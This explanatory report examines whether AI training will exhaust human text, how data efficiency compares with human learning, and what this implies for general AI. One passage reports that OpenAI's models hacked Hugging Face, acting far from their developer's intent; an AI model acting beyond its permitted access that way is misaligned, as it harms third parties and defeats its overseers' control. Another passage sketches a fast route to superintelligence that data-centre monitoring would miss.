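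The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and says training sets are approaching this limit. Qwen3's training set, at 36 trillion tokens, is well past it. The two estimates can both be right, because researchers have no agreed measure of quality and Qwen3's training set includes generated text. By FineWeb-Edu's strict standard, for example, FineWeb contains only 1.3 trillion usable tokens.

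### When would training runs use it all?

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training text in two ways. First, they fitted a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which grew 2.4-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). Second, they projected the growth of computation and calculated how much text compute-optimal training would need at 20 tokens per parameter. In the second projection, demand grows more slowly after about 2030 because chips, electricity and money limit how fast computation can grow.

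"Will we run out of data?" gives its two projections equal weight and estimates a median date of 2028 for the first training run to use the full stock of human text, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 85,000 times as many as Chinchilla's training took (our calculation).

Overtraining makes the text run out sooner. A model trained on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computation, which moves exhaustion to 2027. At a hundred times the optimal number, the stock would have run out in 2025. Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but 39 for the largest Llama 3.1, so developers seem to overtrain their biggest models less.

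Training sets have grown faster than the growth in computation alone would require. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute-optimal training would need only about 2.1 times as much text each year (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the text used has actually grown 2.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes puts the figure at 3.7-fold. From Chinchilla in March 2022 to Qwen3 in April 2025, training sets grew about 2.9-fold a year (own arithmetic).

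The team's original forecast, from 2022, was right about demand but underestimated supply. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the team's summary, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The team had estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 passed that total in 2024 with 15 trillion training tokens. But by then researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers. This finding raised the estimated stock fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

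The revised forecast also matched the growth in published training sets for at least a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. In April 2025, Qwen3 used 2.4 times as many and Llama 4 Scout about 2.7 times as many, although Scout's total includes images. Some later published training sets were smaller, such as GLM 4.5's in August 2025, which Epoch AI lists at 23 trillion tokens. The leading companies keep their totals secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has continued. If training sets have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Qwen3, the largest now hold about 130 trillion tokens and would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2027 (own arithmetic).

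*AI in 2030* keeps the estimated stock of human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It concludes that this text might run out before 2030, but that other kinds of data would probably let training keep growing.

### A race between demand and efficiency

Let S be the effective stock of text and U the amount that the largest training runs use now. Suppose demand would grow g-fold a year with unchanged methods, while better methods cut the text needed by a factor of e a year. After t years, the largest runs use U(g/e)^t tokens. Setting this equal to S gives the time until exhaustion:

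$$t = \frac{\log(S/U)}{\log(g/e)}$$

If data efficiency improves at least as fast as demand for text grows, the stock of human text never runs out. With 30 trillion tokens in use, a stock of 300 trillion and demand growing 2.5-fold a year, the text lasts 2.5 years without any efficiency gain and 6 years if efficiency improves 1.7-fold a year.

The next table gives the number of years from April 2025 until human text runs out (own arithmetic). It assumes an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and starts from the 40 trillion used to train Llama 4 Scout, the largest total based on a developer's figure. The efficiency gains are the yearly rates used above to project when the gap would close.

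| Growth in demand | No efficiency gain | 1.11 a year | 1.26 a year | 1.73 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 a year | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 2.7 a year | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 3.7 a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

About a year and a half of each wait has already passed, so the shortest is ending now and the longest ends in 2031. If demand grows 2.7-fold a year and efficiency improves 1.26-fold, a stock ten times larger adds only three years. Villalobos and colleagues expect the searchable web to grow by no more than 10% a year, so new writing adds a few months at most.

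To never run out of human text, developers would need data efficiency to improve at least 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues think efficiency may already be improving fast enough, citing algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year. But that figure measures savings in computation, and by the square-root rule it corresponds to only a 1.6-fold reduction each year in the text needed.

Making human text last a few more years requires a much smaller gain in data efficiency than matching people does. To keep demand within 300 trillion tokens until spring 2030, developers would need a total data multiplier of 11 if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, or 19 if it grows 2.7-fold (own arithmetic). That is about four doublings of data efficiency, whereas closing a 30,000-fold gap, the middle estimate, would take about fifteen. Developers could therefore have enough text for years while their models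 still needed thousands of times more than a person does.

Over a longer period, the two goals are closer together. If demand kept growing at the same rates until 2035, offsetting that growth would take a multiplier of 850 to 2,700, which is similar to the low estimate of the gap. Computation probably can't grow fast enough to support that much demand, though.

### Why might efficiency gains not save text?

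The race formula assumes that developers use better methods to train equally good models on less text, but competition gives them a reason to train better models on as much text as before.

The scaling law shows how much text a developer would save with a fixed computing budget. Suppose a new method makes each token worth m of the old ones but doesn't change what a parameter is worth. The data term becomes B/(mD)^b, and the best split between model size and data satisfies

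$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{(mD)^{b}}, \qquad \text{with } ND \text{ fixed, so} \qquad D \propto m^{-b/(a+b)}$$

With the refitted exponents, b/(a + b) is 0.51, so doubling data efficiency reduces the best amount of text to train on by only about 30%. The developer uses the freed computation to train a larger network. If the method also makes parameters twice as useful, the best amount of text hardly changes, and the whole gain goes into a better model (own arithmetic).

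Training sets grew at least 2.4-fold a year while researchers were making training more efficient. That growth already reflects past improvements in methods, so dividing it by e may count some savings twice. If developers keep using their efficiency gains as they have, the first column of waits in the table is the best guide. The other columns apply if developers start using more of those gains to save text.

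Once developers have used all the text, they could still train larger networks on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring the same improvement as up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. It would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and progress would continue for three to six years, but ever more slowly. The ceiling of about seven on how many times less text larger networks need gives a similar result, because compute-optimal training on seven times as much text takes about 50 times the computation (own arithmetic).

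### Would scarcity speed up research?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues argued that a shortage of text would lead to larger advances in data efficiency. Unlabelled text had never been scarce, so researchers had little reason to use it efficiently, and easy improvements probably remained. Two years later, the team noted that leading laboratories spent far more on computation than on data. They expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck, and they expected the resulting work on efficiency and new sources of data to succeed. Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants have already begun this kind of work.

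A laboratory that is short of text can improve its models without making learning more efficient. It might buy specialist data or move computation into reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written data for this stage, from which it generated trillions. If this kind of training keeps improving models, developers will have less reason to make pretraining more efficient. Scarcity should still increase spending on data efficiency, but nobody knows by how much, or how much that spending would speed up progress.

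In 2022, members of Epoch AI's team estimated about a 20% chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

### What could extend the supply?

Because demand grows exponentially, even very large new sources don't last long. If demand grows 2.7-fold a year, doubling the supply makes it last about eight months longer. The next table uses Villalobos and colleagues' estimates of how much raw material each source holds, in tokens or their equivalent. The last column is this report's own calculation, which adds each source to the 510 trillion tokens on the searchable web and assumes that the new material is just as useful for training.

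| Source | Estimated size (trillion tokens) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | 760 | 11 months |
| Private messages | About 1,000 | 13 months |
| Images | 300 | 6 months |
| Video | 1,350 | 16 months |
| All four | About 3,400 | 2 years |

#### Private and paid text

Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever has said the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this and points out that developers have trained almost all their models on the public web. OpenMined develops software for working with private data, so it has an interest in this view, but its point about the public web is sound.

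The amount of private text is very uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text four platforms hold and divided each amount by that platform's share of web traffic. The estimate based on Reddit is 140 trillion tokens across all such platforms, while the one based on Facebook is 3,000 trillion. They doubt that developers could use much of this text. People didn't expect companies to train on their posts and messages, so doing so would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be lower in quality than web pages, and rival companies control different parts of it.

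Developers can also pay for text. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in 2024 that technology companies were hiring skilled writers and experts, and that OpenAI and Google had negotiated licensing deals worth millions. This can supply specialist knowledge, but it is too expensive for getting text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

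#### Images, video and interaction

The estimates for images and video depend on how many text tokens each image counts as. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30, between a low estimate of three and the hundreds that image-processing networks often use, and treated each second of video as a new image. From their stated inputs, the total for video should be about 4,000 trillion tokens instead of 1,350 trillion, which would delay the point when data runs out by just over two years (own arithmetic). The more optimistic *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio could expand the public stock tenfold or more.

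A model can learn little from a large number of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, so developers need new techniques to extract what is useful. Models also do worse on simple questions about pictures than on comparable questions about text, according to *AI in 2030*. Video's main advantage is that people can easily make more of it. If every image sensor manufactured in 2020 recorded for a year, the footage would be about a thousand times longer than all the video now online.

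Models could also learn by interacting with people and the world. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to do this to learn things about the world that no person knows. In conversations with users, only the users' side is new human text. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which over a year exceeds Qwen3's entire training set. Experiments in the physical world would provide entirely new information, but they take time and money. So far there is little evidence that interaction reduces the amount of text a language model needs, and none of BabyLM's interaction entries beat its text-only models.

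#### Synthetic data

Generated text is the only source that could grow as fast as demand. It works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, coding and games. For example, researchers trained AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. Most writing can't be checked this way, so researchers are trying to train models as judges for other subjects, but *AI in 2030* calls it uncertain how broad and lasting the benefits of synthetic data will be. Generating and checking synthetic data also takes computation that developers could otherwise use for training.

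Repeated training on unchecked model output can make models worse. *RePro* (2025), a paper on rewriting web pages for training, cites experiments in which models degenerated rapidly when each was trained on the previous one's output. Models lose rare knowledge first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model writes a million documents to train its successor. Even if each of those documents has the same one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the fact, there is a 37% chance that none of them does (own arithmetic with invented inputs), in which case the successor can't learn it. Keeping human text in the mixture reduces the problem, so it is safer to add synthetic data to human text than to replace human text with it.

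Generated text also makes new human writing harder to find. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a finding that 74% of newly published web pages contain AI-generated material, and an estimate that 30% to 40% of the text on the active web is synthetic. The first figure counts any page with some generated text, so it doesn't measure how much of the new text is generated.

Machine translation caused a similar problem earlier. A commenter on the 2022 forecast recalled that as Google Translate improved, people published machine translations of their websites, and programs that gathered translated text for training collected them too. Screening them out took a lot of work. Another commenter suggested training only on text from trusted sources or from before generated writing became common. The supply of older text is fixed, however.

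## What follows for general AI if the gap stays open?

On the measured trends, developers could use up the stock of human text while their models still need thousands of times more of it than a person does. Some sceptics infer that general AI is far off. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A general agent must be able to learn new tasks from little data.
2. Current methods can't produce a system that does this.
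3. So current methods won't produce general agents, including dangerous ones.

Yarrow Bouchard gives the fullest version in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), putting the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard writes about timelines and says little about danger, so the last clause goes beyond the essay's claim. Tucker and colleagues name Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus among the researchers who have taken the need for large amounts of data as a sign that current techniques are limited, though that view doesn't commit them to any forecast about general agents.

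Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system. Bouchard credits it with 60,000 years of play against itself and a professional with 23 years of practice, as if the player had spent every waking hour on the game from birth to age 35. On those figures, people learn more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a LessWrong essay by Samuel Knoche (2026), gives AlphaStar 13,300 years instead, which lowers the ratio to just under 600 (own arithmetic).

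Bouchard also argues that having a skill includes adapting when the situation changes. AlphaStar's win rate eventually levelled off among the game's best players. Some of them guessed that it levelled off because the same few hundred opponents kept playing AlphaStar and learned its weaknesses, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. This explanation is anecdotal, but any system with fixed parameters could have the same problem.

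### Does an agent have to learn quickly to be useful?

Patel agrees with much of Bouchard's diagnosis but thinks models that learn slowly can still take over a lot of work. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train a person who could then work on only one project at a time, but an AI developer can afford to train a model this way because that model can serve billions of sessions.

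Suppose that collecting the data and training a model for a task costs F, that running the model once costs c, and that paying a person to do the task once costs w. The training has paid for itself after n uses, where

$$n = \frac{F}{w - c}$$

If F is $100 million, a person charges $50 to do a task and the model costs $1 to run, the developer breaks even after about 2 million uses. A common office task could reach that number quickly, but a task that comes up 1,000 times a year would take about 2,000 years. A tenfold improvement in data efficiency that cut F to $10 million would only shorten that to about 200 years (own arithmetic with invented inputs).

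Patel expects the difficulty to remain in jobs whose problems change from day to day and are far from anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He also cites robotics, where a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

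F may also rise steeply for long tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens generated.

The formula assumes that the data is for sale, but Bouchard points out that much of it doesn't exist. For privacy reasons, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, and negotiators rarely record their private talks. A factory worker may use a tool that appears in no online video. Tasks also change, sometimes before a developer has earned back the cost of training a model on the old version.

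Knoche accepts that people would keep doing work that is too rare or changes too fast to train models for, unless models can learn it from a few examples in a prompt. He still expects rapid automation elsewhere, even if models always remain a hundred times less data-efficient than people, because each extra copy of a trained model needs only the computation to run it. So the first step of the sceptical argument may be true of a general agent by definition, but a system can do a large share of the world's paid work without meeting that definition.

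### Can a trained model learn within the prompt?

A more direct objection to the second step is that a trained model can learn something new from its prompt without changing any parameters. According to Knoche, a frontier model will often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example, and can use a new programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once.

As the model reads, each layer combines information from different parts of the prompt, so an example changes the internal state the model uses to make predictions. The parameters already hold a lot of general knowledge, so the example only has to show how to apply it. Knoche compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal. The child needs only one example because she already knows about animals, horses and stripes.

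Knoche doesn't test these claims, though in *More open questions* Patel also calls models very data-efficient within a prompt. The disagreement is about how far such learning goes. A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes or trains on it. One commenter on Knoche's essay expects larger language models to become general anyway, but to remain slow at learning deep skills. In a comment under the 2025 essay, Bouchard says that even a system that kept learning after release would be incompetent at most human jobs, because it would learn too little from each new experience.

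The ARC-AGI tests come close to measuring this by using unfamiliar abstract puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In the same discussion, Bouchard called them perhaps the only meaningful benchmarks of progress towards general AI. Knoche thinks the results of the past two years suggest that models with richer general knowledge need less data to learn a new abstract pattern, and that the amount is falling towards what people need.

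If Knoche is right about the trend, the second step doesn't hold for all new tasks. But the scores don't account for what the model learned before the test, including any practice on similar puzzles, and a puzzle takes much less learning than a job. Another commenter on Knoche's essay argued that even abstract tests like these favour anyone who shares human assumptions about pictures, so people's scores don't reflect learning ability alone.

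### How far have systems come anyway?

Bouchard also doubted that developers could make up for slow learning with more computation. Bouchard cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. A reader objected that better algorithms also drive progress, and that nobody knows how much computation general AI would need.

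Systems have improved a lot since then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

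This measures what models can do after training and doesn't account for how much data the training took. The tasks come mainly from software and research engineering, where code is plentiful and programs can check the answers. A 50% success rate is also far below what many employers need. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists reliability alongside data efficiency and notes that some work requires a success rate of 99.999%. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 14 minutes at 99% (own arithmetic). Real failures don't follow this simple rule, but the 50% horizon overstates how long anyone could leave a model unsupervised.

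The last step, about danger, is the weakest. OpenAI's models have already hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Knoche says that important questions remain about how the incident began, but that the models behaved very far from anything OpenAI intended. Those models came from current training methods, which need a lot of data. Developers can teach models to hack despite poor data efficiency, for the same reasons they can teach them to program. Knoche expects progress to stay uneven, with superhuman programmers arriving well before agents that remember their experiences over long periods. He thinks that order has some benefit for safety but is not a lasting barrier to dangerous capabilities.

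### Will the missing method be cheap or expensive?

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models won't become general and that something fundamental is missing, but he is far more worried. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the missing piece is a fairly simple learning method that the human brain already uses and someone will eventually find. He guesses, without much confidence, that this will take 5 to 25 years. He notes that one brain design has learned farming, science and rocketry without modification. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language even invented one together, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would never start producing grammar.

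He expects the new method to need very little computation, and guesses that one video-game graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the computation used to train Chinchilla, a language model from that year, is 6 × 10^20 operations, which a chip performing 10^14 operations a second would finish in about ten weeks (own arithmetic). He bases the guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on its data efficiency. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes (own arithmetic).

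If Byrnes is right, there would be very little warning before the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A system that has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, would produce few useful results for most of its development, and nothing would stop it at the human level. Byrnes therefore expects zero to two years between the time the method looks irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system, and governments that monitor giant data centres would miss them.

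Knoche thinks the gap has ordinary causes: people start with rich knowledge, have much larger networks and probably practise in imagination, while developers have had little reason to use less text. He thinks developers can mostly close it with familiar tools, such as learned simulators, replay of old experience and larger networks. Nearly all of these use more computation to learn more from each example. He doubts that developers could train a general system on a computing budget within a factor of a thousand of the best consumer chip's.

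Expensive training would limit the first general AI systems to organisations with large data centres, and governments could still track the training runs. Knoche is less sure what happens after training, because the finished model might be small enough to run on a consumer chip. Expensive training also doesn't guarantee a long warning. As one commenter on his essay pointed out, reinforcement learning with checkable answers became central to every frontier model within 2025, and a missing method could spread just as fast.

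Driving illustrates the disagreement between Byrnes and Knoche. Byrnes says no existing algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche replies that a network able to do this might not fit on a car's computer. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion four-bit parameters. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried this.

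In experiments on limited text, known ways of using extra computation have saved only a factor of three or four in data beyond a few repeated passes, and a network of unlimited size would save a factor of about seven from a compute-optimal start. This supports Knoche's view that saving data takes a lot of computation, but it gives little reason to expect familiar tools to close a thousands-fold gap. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how the cortex works and that existing simulations of it are toys. His claim that the method needs little computation therefore depends on a theory of the brain that nobody has yet turned into a working program.

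### Who gains when data needs fall?

Tucker and colleagues separate two effects of better data efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, because they need less data. The performance effect lets everyone do better with the data they already have.

Tucker and colleagues find that small firms would gain most from better data efficiency only in some cases. An improvement that raises customers' use of a product by 5% is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to a newcomer. Where the best system takes nearly the whole market, better learning for every firm leaves the ranking unchanged. Small improvements can also be very valuable when a system is already almost perfect. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. If only the firms with the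 most data can make a product such as a driverless car safe enough to sell, the market becomes more concentrated.

Their analysis leaves out the cost of computation, which Byrnes and Knoche disagree about. If the method is as cheap as Byrnes expects, the access effect would reach almost anyone with a good chip. If Knoche is right, a small firm would need less data but more computation, so it would still be shut out.

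The current dependence on data may be helping smaller developers. Patel cites a finding by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks they catch up so quickly because they can train on the leading models' outputs, which amounts to copying their data. Competitors can't copy a training method that way, so if progress came to depend on a much better method that was kept secret, the leader might keep its advantage for longer.

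The effect on privacy depends on how much an extra piece of data is worth. Tucker and colleagues argue that if better learning acts like multiplying everyone's data by a constant, each new item becomes more valuable, and companies have more reason to collect it. Under the scaling law for text, each new item becomes less valuable. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, an extra token would lower the loss only 43% as much as before (own arithmetic from the refit). Companies might then collect less, but they could infer more about people from the data they already hold.

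Misuse also becomes easier when systems need less data. Tucker and colleagues cite a 2019 system that could make a convincing fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames, and note that a system needing thousands of hours of footage would have been much less disruptive. Defenders get better tools as well, so the overall effect depends on whether attack or defence improves faster in each field. Human feedback is among the most expensive kinds of data, so AI systems that learn from less of it would be more practical for people to supervise. But developers who can get good results from a small dataset may release systems that were trained on too few rare cases to handle them safely.
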